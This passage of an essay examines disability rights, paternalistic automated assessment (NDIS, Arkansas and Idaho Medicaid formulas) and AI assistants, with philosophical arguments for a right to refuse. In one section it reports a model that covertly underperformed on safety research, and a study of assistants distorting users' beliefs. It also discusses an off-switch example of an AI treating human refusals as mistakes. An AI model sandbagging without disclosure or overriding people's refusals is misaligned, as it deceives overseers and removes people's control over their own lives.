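The government has delayed the new method from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027, after 1,518 people and organizations responded to a first consultation that left out the draft rules on assessments and budgets. Many respondents stressed that participants must keep the right to challenge decisions, and some wanted to see the assessment report before the agency set a budget. A previous government had already dropped an earlier plan for "independent assessments" in July 2021, as iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* reports, after disability groups objected that a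 system built around 400 typical people could not capture the variety among participants.

Organized protest has therefore stopped one version of formula planning and helped delay another. Disabled people won those changes by making the policy politically damaging, but this did not give them a right to refuse its results. A participant whose budget is too small in 2027 will not be able to call on 1,500 other people to object to it.

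### An aged-care tool that assessors must accept

Australia already has a similar rule for older people who want help at home. Brennan and colleagues report that the government introduced its Integrated Assessment Tool in July 2024 and that human assessors must accept the result. By March 2026 people had asked for 834 reviews. Demand for advocacy services had risen by half since the tool arrived, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry.

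These figures are concerning, but they do not show how often the tool is wrong. The number of reviews means little without the number of assessments, and someone with dementia may never ask for a review. Australia also brought in a new aged-care law in November 2025, which may explain some of the extra demand for advocates.

Under that law, an official called the System Governor oversees automated decisions and can override them, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Automating administrative processes*. But the assessor who has visited the person at home and watched them try to stand up cannot change the tool's result.

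### Formulas that Arkansas and Idaho had to defend in court

American lawsuits have revealed more about how such formulas fail. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people on Medicaid should get. The state then had the nurses ask a fixed set of questions, and a formula used the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, which determined their hours. State officials argued that this was fairer because two nurses could treat similar people differently.

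The journalist Colin Lecher described the results in *The Verge* in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people whose hours had fallen, and the case revealed several errors. A software company had installed a version of the formula that ignored problems with diabetes. Another coding error gave hundreds of people with cerebral palsy the wrong hours, mostly too few. One assessment recorded "no foot problems" for a person with an amputated foot, which was literally true but useless for judging how much help the person needed.

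In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the formula in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, and a lower court ruled against the state again in 2018. The judges objected mainly that the state had changed the rules without proper public notice, and they did not have to decide whether the formula was accurate. But without the lawsuit, the state might have kept using the faulty code, since neither Dobbs nor her nurse could see it.

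Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, officials refused to explain the calculation and called it a trade secret. Participants sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and a federal court made the state disclose the formula. The state had built it from past records after discarding about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy participants' constitutional right to due process. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

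Both explanations fit part of this history. Better data and better code would have prevented many of the errors, as the information explanation predicts. But Arkansas took discretion away from the nurses, who could see when a person needed more help, and gave the decision to a formula that had no way to detect this. In both states, officials examined the errors only after people with legal power forced them to. A more accurate formula would make fewer mistakes, but the people affected would still need a way to expose the mistakes that remained.

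### Does cost control explain these failures?

One objection is that governments adopted these formulas to save money, a motive a benevolent optimizer would not have, so the failures might reveal little about how it would behave. Australia's government has been open about its reasons. The memorandum lists "uncontrolled inflation" in support costs among the scheme's problems and gives a target for yearly cost growth of 5 or 6 percent, or lower. Since October 2026 the agency has also been reducing budgets for social participation and daily living skills as participants' plans come up for reassessment. Officials can make these cuts without believing that seeing friends less is good for participants.

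The objection is largely right about motive, because denying someone money to protect a budget is not paternalism. Oregon's Medicaid ranking raised the same difficulty, since its planners also had to divide a limited sum.

These cases also call for a different remedy. María can turn down the monitoring robot and keep the life she had, but if Tammy Dobbs had turned down 32 hours of care, she would have had none. A veto does not help someone who needs more than the system offers, so Dobbs needed a person or a court with the power to increase her hours.

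We can test how much of the evidence holds up by imagining that each government had twice as much money but kept the same formula.

| Problem | Would a larger budget solve it? |
|---|---|
| Cuts to Australian budgets for social participation | Yes, if the government then reversed them |
| Arkansas's error about cerebral palsy | No, people with cerebral palsy would still get less than others with similar needs |
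| Idaho's unreliable records | No, some people would still get too little and others more than they needed |
| The planned limit on Australia's tribunal | Partly, because fewer people would need to appeal |

The coding and data errors therefore remain useful evidence, because a benevolent system could make them too. Its designers' good intentions would not help anyone find the errors sooner. With generous funding, the errors might even go unnoticed for longer, since people who have enough help rarely ask how it was calculated.

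An agency may also limit appeals because it trusts its formula, not only to control costs. Such an agency will see most appeals as attempts to get more than a fair share, and each successful one as a new inconsistency. The confident AI in the off-switch example reasoned in much the same way when it treated most refusals as mistakes, even though it had no budget. Australia's agency has both motives, so we can't tell from its conduct which matters more.

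Benevolence would not remove scarcity either. An AI that cared equally about everyone would still have to divide a limited number of care workers. An extra hour for Dobbs might mean one fewer for her neighbor, so the AI could not give each of them the final say over their own hours. In such cases, the structural explanation supports giving people an independent appeal that can change the result, and a right to refuse any particular kind of help.

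### General AI assistants

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are a useful comparison because the companies that sell them do not save money when a disabled person is told she needs less help, though they still have reasons to keep users happy. A user can also tell the assistant anything, ask again or ignore the answer.

Developers publish rules about how far these assistants should follow users' choices. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should care about users' long-term well-being and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy, and this seems to cover María's refusal.

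OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) restricts benevolence more directly. The assistant may voice concerns but should respect the user's final decision. It also should not try to benefit humanity unless someone has instructed it to, so if ChatGPT follows this rule, it is not a benevolent optimizer.

Both documents are company policies, so the companies can rewrite them. They also let a business that builds a product on the models, or a care home that sets up an assistant for its residents, restrict what the assistant will do. Anthropic's constitution includes a few protections that the business or care home cannot remove, one of which is that Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. This is much less useful to a resident who has no phone or choice of other services than to someone who has both.

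Rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave, and users can object to a refusal only if they know about it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that this was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

Users can also give up control voluntarily. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, used an automated method to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments on the user's behalf, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Rates were higher when people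 asked about relationships and other personal matters.

In many of these conversations, users asked the assistant to take over. Some wanted a verdict on a partner's behavior, and others asked for a complete message and apparently sent it unchanged. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A developer that trained a model to maximize such ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage this pattern.

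This is not paternalism in the usual sense, because the users invited the advice and could reject it. But it shows a weakness in relying on a veto, since people do not refuse advice they like. The study covers users in general and is based on transcripts, which mostly do not show what people did afterwards or whether the advice turned out well. A disabled person who asks for a finished letter to a benefits office may be saving her energy for something she cares about more.

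### When an assistant remembers a disability

Many AI assistants now remember details from earlier conversations. If a user once mentions that she is autistic, the assistant may take this into account months later. Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied how such a disclosure can affect advice in *"Are We Writing an Advice Column for Spock Here?"*. They turned 12 common stereotypes about autism into requests for advice on whether to do one thing or another. Then they collected 345,000 answers from six language models and compared the answers to requests that mentioned autism with the answers to requests that did not.

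When the user mentioned autism, the models more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. The researchers interviewed 11 autistic people about the results. Some found this advice affirming, while others thought it treated autistic people like children or discouraged them from growing.

The models had a relevant fact about the user, and their advice was apparently meant to be considerate. "Stay home" may be excellent advice for someone who finds parties exhausting but wrong for someone who wants more friends and is nervous about going, so a model would have to ask the user which is the case.

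Wohn and colleagues disclosed the disability in the request itself, so their results show how models respond to a disclosed disability, but not how often an assistant brings one up from memory when the user hasn't mentioned it in that conversation. Researchers could test this fairly easily by mentioning a disability in one conversation, asking for unrelated advice in a later one, and comparing the answers with those from an account with no such disclosure.

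Making the assistant forget every disclosure would be a poor solution. A wheelchair user who asks for a hotel does not want to explain again that she can't climb stairs, and someone who types with an eye tracker has even more reason to avoid repeating himself. Users need control over when the assistant uses the information. ChatGPT, for example, lets them delete saved memories or turn memory off. But suppose a woman mentions her autism in March while shopping for headphones, and in June she asks whether to go to a colleague's party. If the assistant suggests a quiet evening at home without saying why, she has no reason to check its memory.

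## Philosophical arguments: can good judgement replace a right to refuse?

Suppose engineers fixed every error described so far. The Arkansas formula would give people with cerebral palsy the right number of care hours, and an assistant would ask an autistic user what she wanted before suggesting a quiet evening. Several philosophers have given reasons to think people would still need a right to refuse. Arguments about missing concepts and about power imply that even a careful system would make new mistakes, while those about domination and disrespect apply even if it made none.

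### Wrongs that nobody has named yet

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who developed the idea of hermeneutical injustice, thinks people lack words for parts of their own experience because more powerful groups shaped the available concepts. Liberal Currents' *Disability and Hermeneutical Injustice* quotes her examples, such as treating sexual harassment as flirting and post-natal depression as hysteria. Before people had the term "sexual harassment", a survey of office workers might have recorded a lot of flirting and no harassment, even if every woman answered honestly.

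Ableism is a concept of this kind. Reynolds and Timpe, in *Disability and Social Epistemology*, use a definition of it that the organizer Talila Lewis developed in conversation with disabled people. A resident of an institution in 1900 could have reported a cruel attendant or a cold ward. She could hardly have reported ableism, because she lacked the concept that would have let her connect her treatment with that of deaf pupils and asylum patients.

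The argument's premises are that people can report a wrong clearly only if they have a concept for it, and that disabled people created many of theirs by organizing. If both are true, an AI trained on every report written before the organizing began would miss some wrongs, and a current AI will miss the ones nobody has named yet.

Values can be missing in the same way. Stramondo (2016), in *Why Bioethics Needs a Disability Moral Psychology*, quotes the historian Paul Longmore, who wrote that disabled people had come to prize self-determination over self-sufficiency and interdependence over independence. Longmore thought they had worked out these values as a group. A care planner without these values might score a man who spends two hours dressing himself above one who gets help, dresses in ten minutes and goes to work.

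The best reply is that an AI might form such concepts itself, or help people form them. It could find a pattern in thousands of complaints whose writers each thought they were alone. Stramondo's own view gives this reply some support. He thinks living with a disability changes how people perceive moral problems before they share any ideology, so individual reports may already contain the material for these concepts.

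But somebody has to judge whether a proposed concept fits, because the label determines the remedy. Suppose an AI groups complaints about waiters and doctors who talk to a wheelchair user's companion instead of to the user, and labels them "poor communication". The people who complained might answer that they heard every word and that the problem is being treated like children.

Consultation could correct that label, so the argument does not by itself justify a veto. But people can refuse something without having a concept of what is wrong with it. The children at Roehampton took off their artificial arms without any theory of why the arms were wrong. A right to refuse can therefore protect people from a wrong in the years before anyone can explain it.

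### Power and moral blindness

Elizabeth Anderson thinks that people with unaccountable power tend to confuse what is right with what they want. In her view, arguments rarely correct this confusion, because the powerful can safely ignore them, but resistance from the people they control often does. If she is right, a decision-maker whom nobody can resist will keep moral errors that resistance would have corrected.

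Her main evidence comes from the abolition of slavery. In the interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), she discusses Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, but he wanted most enslaved people to wait decades for freedom. According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet accepted that slavery violated universal human rights, but he reached this conclusion by imagining that freed people would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could meanwhile teach them to use freedom responsibly.

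Slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson answers that enslaved people steadily escaped north, while no free workers went south and asked to be enslaved. An AI could draw the same conclusion from the same facts, so this example partly supports the information explanation. But those facts existed only because some people managed to run away, and if escape had been impossible, the slaveholders' claim would have been much harder to disprove.

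A decision-maker working alone can also misread outcome data. Tam describes Anderson's account of how white abolitionists judged emancipation. They saw that food production had fallen and that freed people refused to work long hours, and they took both as signs that these people could not handle freedom. In fact, many were growing food for themselves instead of sugar, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. An AI that measured success by output would have reached the abolitionists' conclusion even with perfect figures. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that societies are more likely to correct such biases when everyone affected helps design and interpret the experiment.

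If power corrupted slaveholders' moral reasoning through self-interest, an AI that wants only people's good should be immune to the same error. This argument works less well for Condorcet, who did not defend gradual emancipation on economic grounds. Anderson attributes his mistake to his privilege and his isolation from enslaved people. An AI could be similarly isolated if it learned about care-home residents mainly from staff notes that the residents never saw.

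An AI may also learn from people who do have interests to protect. In *Bioethics and the Power Asymmetry Contextualizing Experience*, Stramondo (2023) responds to Nelson and colleagues, who think personal experience is both an asset and a liability in ethical debates, partly because it can give people a stake in the result. Stramondo, who uses a wheelchair, replies that people who walk have a stake too, since they would bear some of the burden of change. At a bioethics conference in 2022, he waited nearly four hours for an accessible taxi, and later that week he found that a reception was at the top of a flight of stairs. An AI that discounted his testimony as self-interested should also discount the views of colleagues who benefit from cheaper venues, but it could easily miss their interest because people seldom mention it.

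Tam disputes the history. Enslaved people did not take part equally or directly in the British campaign against the slave trade, which began in 1787 and succeeded in 1807. Most campaigners were white Britons. Tam argues that many people already thought the trade was wrong, and that campaigners succeeded by persuading the British that it dishonored their nation. Legislatures have also protected animals and small children, who never organized.

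If Tam is right, people can win protection without holding power themselves, so victims contesting their treatment is helpful but not always necessary. The campaigners still needed Parliament, which could overrule the slave traders. For an AI, the equivalent would be an outside body with the authority to change its decisions, and the AI's good intentions would not create one.

### Kind masters

Domination comes from *dominus*, the Latin for a slave's master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines it as another agent's power to interfere more or less at will in a person's choices. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving the person about it. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but chooses not to. The worker can therefore speak freely only with the employer's permission. In *Just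 freedom*, an interview in Prospect, Pettit makes the same point about living under someone's power "even if that other person is really nice to you".

Interference and domination can therefore occur separately. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this idea to AI, gives the example of a passenger who unknowingly takes another passenger's favorite seat on the Metro. This interferes with the other passenger's plans but does her no injustice. A resident whose care system has never overruled her may still be dominated.

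The argument is that people are free only if nobody can interfere at will in their important choices. A benevolent optimizer with unchecked power can interfere in this way, so people who live under it are not free, however well it treats them. This objection applies even if no historical error recurs. Because it does not depend on such errors, it gives no evidence that they will recur, and it may not persuade someone who cares only about how well people's lives go.

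Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, doubts that the mere possibility of interference wrongs anyone. As Pettit reports the objection, almost any group could join forces and overpower almost anyone. If that possibility were enough for domination, everyone would always be dominated and no reform could help. *Being Free, Feeling Free* presents a related objection, that freedom depends on how probable interference is. On that view, people would be almost entirely free under an AI that had a one-in-a-million chance of ever interfering.

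Pettit answers the objection that domination is everywhere by distinguishing power that someone already has from power they might gain. Suppose a system controls the locks and medication in a care home. It already has power over the residents, whatever the chance that it will use it. If the system controls only the lights, but a future update might connect it to the locks, the residents are not yet dominated. They might be later, and they should worry about that in proportion to its probability. The distinction deals well with the objection, but it does less to persuade someone who thinks that only probabilities matter.

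Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls domination an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, protection from invasion and objection to social hierarchy. He thinks the second explains much of what is wrong with having a master, who is a social superior. In his view, only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another, so nobody could be inferior to an AI, though they could be inferior to the people who run it.

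In practice, Kolodny's view may lead to a similar conclusion about care homes. According to Pettit, Kolodny finds inequalities of power less objectionable when they are, among other things, brief, limited in scope and easy to escape. If staff use an AI to set a resident's bedtime every night and she has nowhere else to live, their power over her is neither brief nor easy to escape. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends another version of the theory, by Dorothea Gädeke, in which a power to interfere counts as domination only if it rests on a lasting inequality in society. A guardian's legal authority over a disabled adult seems to meet that condition.

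Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, use Pettit's theory to argue for automation. They argue that a computer program has no will, so being subject to one does not mean being subject to another's will. Under the old system in Arkansas, a disabled woman had reason to stay on good terms with the nurse who decided her hours, whereas she could not charm or offend a formula. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a program can transmit its owners' will, as when a bank's loan software serves the bankers. They think a program can reduce domination if elected representatives or their delegates introduce it, people can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept. The Arkansas and Idaho formulas met these conditions poorly, since people had to sue to expose the formulas' faults.

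Their argument applies better to a formula than to a benevolent optimizer. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He is discussing people and groups, but an AI that estimates what is good for a resident and then plans how to bring it about also fits the description. Pettit adds that an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power, and it is unclear whether an AI meets that condition.

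Pettit also proposes a test of freedom: people are free if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A resident might pass this test if a simple formula determined when her refusals were respected. But if an AI judges from her behavior how often she makes mistakes, she has reason to be careful about what she says and does in front of it, because an odd remark today could lead it to override her refusal next month.

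### Substituted judgment and disrespect

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. Adults have authority over certain matters in their own lives. Someone who takes over such a matter because they trust their own judgment more than the other person's fails to respect that authority, even if their judgment is better. *A Third Theory of Paternalism* similarly holds that paternalism is objectionable because it insults people by implying that they cannot make good judgments for themselves.

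This explains why María could resent the monitor even if it worked perfectly, and why the same act can be worse when done to a disabled person. A pension plan that automatically enrolls every employee implies that people in general forget to save, and few employees feel insulted. Enrolling only disabled employees would imply that they in particular can't be relied on to save, a kind of judgement they have heard before.

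The best reply is that some interventions seem justified, especially in a crisis. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) adapts a case in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that she steps onto a downtown train. Her friend pulls her off, which annoys her until she learns that the train was going downtown.

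London and Heidari think such paternalism toward a competent adult is justified if it meets four conditions, which they expect it will rarely do. The table applies the conditions to María and to someone who refuses a ventilator just after a spinal cord injury.

| Condition | The wrong train | María's refusal of the monitor | A newly injured person's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper knows what the person would choose if well informed | Yes | No, unless her stated choice is uninformed | Uncertain |
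| The person lacks a fact that would change the choice | Yes | Not if she understands her risk of a stroke | Possibly, about life after rehabilitation |
| There is no way to inform the person in time | Yes | No | People can describe that life, but she can't yet experience it |
| The burden is proportionate to the risk | Yes, a pull on the arm | Doubtful, since the monitoring never stops | Disputed |

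The friend on the platform acts on the traveler's own values, so she corrects a mistake without replacing the traveler's judgment about where to go. This is compatible with most of what Shiffrin wants to protect. Overriding someone who knows the facts and still disagrees is harder to defend. Pope sets out seven conditions for it, including that the intervention must prevent significant harm and that there must be strong evidence that all the other conditions hold. An AI's own confidence should not count as strong evidence, since it can be confidently wrong about a minority.

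### Control as a value and control as a right

A defender of the benevolent optimizer can accept much of this and still reject the veto. An AI could count control as part of a person's good. It could learn from the Cash and Counseling trials that people are more satisfied when they manage their own help, and from Shiffrin that overruling them is insulting. It would then overrule María only when the benefit outweighed the loss of control and the insult combined. A well-designed optimizer might overrule her very rarely.

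The remaining difference is between a value that other benefits can outweigh and a right that they cannot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that María's control over her home is worth 30 points and the monitor's expected health benefit could be any of three sizes.

| How the AI treats her refusal | Benefit of 20 | Benefit of 35 | Benefit of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a value worth 30 points | Accepts it | Overrules her | Overrules her |
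| As a right that gives way above 200 points | Accepts it | Accepts it | Overrules her |
| As an absolute right | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |

If a new sensor raised the benefit from 20 to 35, an AI that treated control as a value would install the monitor, even though María's wishes and her reasons for them had not changed. A right prevents this by excluding certain considerations from the decision instead of adding one more to the total. Similarly, a judge who learns that a defendant is innocent does not consider how much good a prison sentence might do.

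The last column shows that an AI that recognised an absolute right to refuse would accept a refusal that was almost certain to kill someone, even if it only spared her the loss of something she would barely miss. Many people therefore prefer a right with a threshold. But somebody has to set the threshold and estimate the benefit, and an overconfident AI could wrongly estimate the benefit at more than 200 points.

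London and Heidari reject a single scale because, they argue, adding up a person's good in one number implies that anything in her life can be traded away. In their model, a person's valuation of her life has several components, and one life is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every component. Suppose María's best available life scores 4 for health and 8 for control, and the monitor would change these to 9 and 5. The total rises from 12 to 14, so an optimizer that added the scores would select the monitor. Under their rule, the monitor is impermissible unless María can still have a life that scores at least 4 for health and 8 for control. They also require interactions to leave minimum levels of basic capabilities, such as health and bodily integrity, within a person's reach.

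This protection may be too strong. Almost any intervention makes something a little worse, so a rule that forbids every such loss could prevent help that the person herself would think worthwhile. The model works best when she can decide which losses to accept, which amounts to giving her a veto.

Maximizing people's control also differs from giving each person a right to refuse when several people are involved. *Preserving Republican Freedom* describes designing social structures to maximize the freedom from domination people can expect. It notes that most supporters value this freedom for its contribution to well-being, while the philosopher Rainer Forst defends it on grounds that do not depend on well-being. An AI that maximized control across a care home might force one resident to change rooms if this let five others run their own kitchen. If the resident has a right to stay, the gain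 to the five is no reason to move her.

An optimizing AI could also adopt a rule of accepting all refusals because it expects to misjudge some of them. That would give people something very close to a veto in daily life. But the AI would have reason to keep the rule only while it doubted its own judgment, and in the off-switch game, learning more usually reduces that doubt.

### People who cannot give a clear refusal

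A right to refuse is hardest to apply to people with profound intellectual disabilities. Bach and Kerzner think others can often find a person's will in how they move, what sounds they make and what they want to happen. They quote Audrey Cole, the mother of a man with a profound intellectual disability, who calls human will an "instinctive and inherently human imperative". Observers can describe the same act in ways that reveal this will or hide it. If a man turns his head away when a certain visitor arrives, staff may record this as a reflex or as a request for the visitor to leave.

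A theory based on respect does not always favor a veto. In *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, the philosopher Linda Barclay (2024) argues that surrogate decisions, which one person makes for another, often express more respect for people with severe or profound cognitive disabilities than supported decision-making does. Many who campaign for justice for people with cognitive disabilities regard surrogate decisions as indefensible paternalism, but Barclay thinks that in some cases supported decision-making can suggest that a person lacks equal moral value or a rich inner life. If doctors asked a woman who does not understand surgery to choose between two pictures, then treated the one she touched as her consent, they would have taken less care over her than over an unconscious patient whose family had discussed what mattered to that patient.

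*The Duty Against Paternalism* distinguishes autonomy, which only rational creatures can have, from freedom, which children, people without legal competence and even animals can have. On this view, a choice can deserve some protection even if the person made it badly. This gives a reason to stop when someone being fed pushes away the spoon, even if she has no considered view about nutrition.

Shiffrin thinks paternalism means treating competent adults like children, so her theory avoids the problem of how to treat children themselves. Parents and doctors still have to decide which of a child's refusals to accept, and it helps to ask whether waiting would preserve the child's choice. Surgeons who wanted to amputate part of a child's limb to fit an artificial one could often have waited until she was old enough to decide, but doctors treating a child for meningitis cannot wait. An AI could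 apply this test too, but someone else would need to check its claims of urgency, because it would rely on them every time it overrode a refusal.

### Disagreement and costs to others

Disabled people also disagree about what a right to refuse should include. Stramondo (2016) describes the dispute over physician-assisted suicide, which many bioethicists defend as a patient's free choice. Most disability organizations that have taken a position, including Not Dead Yet, oppose it, although Stramondo notes that the disability movement is not unanimous.

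The textbook test of a free choice, by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, requires that the patient understand the decision and be free from other people's control. Longmore thought a person also needs real alternatives. He cited David Rivlin, a Michigan man with quadriplegia who used a ventilator and lived in a nursing home. Rivlin tried several times to move into the community, but public funding was too low to cover the support he needed. In 1989 a court allowed him to have the ventilator switched off.

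Rivlin's right to refuse worked as intended, but it could not give him an apartment or someone to help him there. Like Tammy Dobbs, he needed more help as well as a right to refuse it. An AI that accepted his refusal at once would have respected his veto but done nothing about his complaint. An AI that kept him alive against his will in the same nursing home would have done worse by almost any standard except survival.

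A veto also works poorly for laws, because a law applies to a whole state. If disability organizations could block a law legalizing assisted suicide, their veto would bind disabled people who wanted that law. The right to refuse works best for decisions about one person. For laws, disabled people need votes and representation, though some of them will be on the losing side.

Other people's interests set a further limit. Pettit requires that everyone be able to exercise the basic liberties at the same time. Every resident can refuse a bath on the same evening without interfering with anyone else, but they cannot all require help getting into bed at midnight if only one attendant works nights, since the attendant also has a right to refuse extra hours. UPIAS objected to fixed bedtimes, but ending them requires money for staff as well as respect for residents' choices.

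Inclusion Canada's *Position Statement* holds that liability and other third-party interests never justify removing someone's right to make decisions. This position is compatible with limiting particular acts. A landlord may forbid all tenants, including one with an intellectual disability, to smoke in bed, but the risk of fire is no reason to let a guardian choose that tenant's friends.

### The dispute over Article 12

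Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) requires governments to recognize disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the power to make decisions that the law recognizes, such as signing a lease or refusing surgery. It differs from mental capacity, which is the ability to understand and weigh a decision. Under guardianship laws, courts usually take legal capacity away from people they judge to lack mental capacity.

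The UN committee that monitors the convention reads Article 12 as forbidding substitute decisions. According to *Removing obstacles to equal recognition for persons with intellectual disability*, the committee's General Comment on the article calls on governments to move away from such decisions completely and promote supported ones. CHRUSP, an organization of users and survivors of psychiatry, quotes the committee's 2012 advice to China to repeal laws that permit guardianship for adults.

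The article itself requires governments to provide support and to adopt safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences", but it does not mention guardianship. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to allow others to make decisions on a person's behalf in some circumstances. The committee's comments are influential but do not bind governments.

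The difference could be large for María, whose stroke affected her memory. On the committee's reading, her son Matthew could explain the risk of another stroke as often and as clearly as he liked, but no court could let him accept the monitor for her. On Australia's reading, a tribunal could appoint him to make that decision as a last resort if she could not understand the risk.

The best argument for the committee's reading is that exceptions spread to more people. Rothman's reformers also began with people who seemed to need someone to decide for them, and officials ended up with wide discretion over many others. If guardianship remains available, a busy court may find it easier to appoint a guardian than to pay for months of support.

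The best argument against supported decision-making is that some people cannot decide even with excellent support, so somebody else will decide in practice. Calling the result the person's own decision hides who made it, whereas a guardian at least has to answer to a court. Under Inclusion Canada's proposal, other people could rely on a supported decision as the adult's own unless they knew the supporter was acting improperly. That would protect disabled people from banks and landlords who refuse to deal with them, but it could also make a supporter's mistake harder to challenge.

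When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after serious efforts, the committee says that whoever acts should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, instead of an outsider's view of her best interests. A program that predicts patients' treatment wishes would produce such an interpretation. If a hospital recorded its output as the patient's own decision, a wrong prediction would look like a choice she had made. A relative who disagreed would have to argue against the patient's apparent wishes, and no one at the hospital would be on record as having made the decision.
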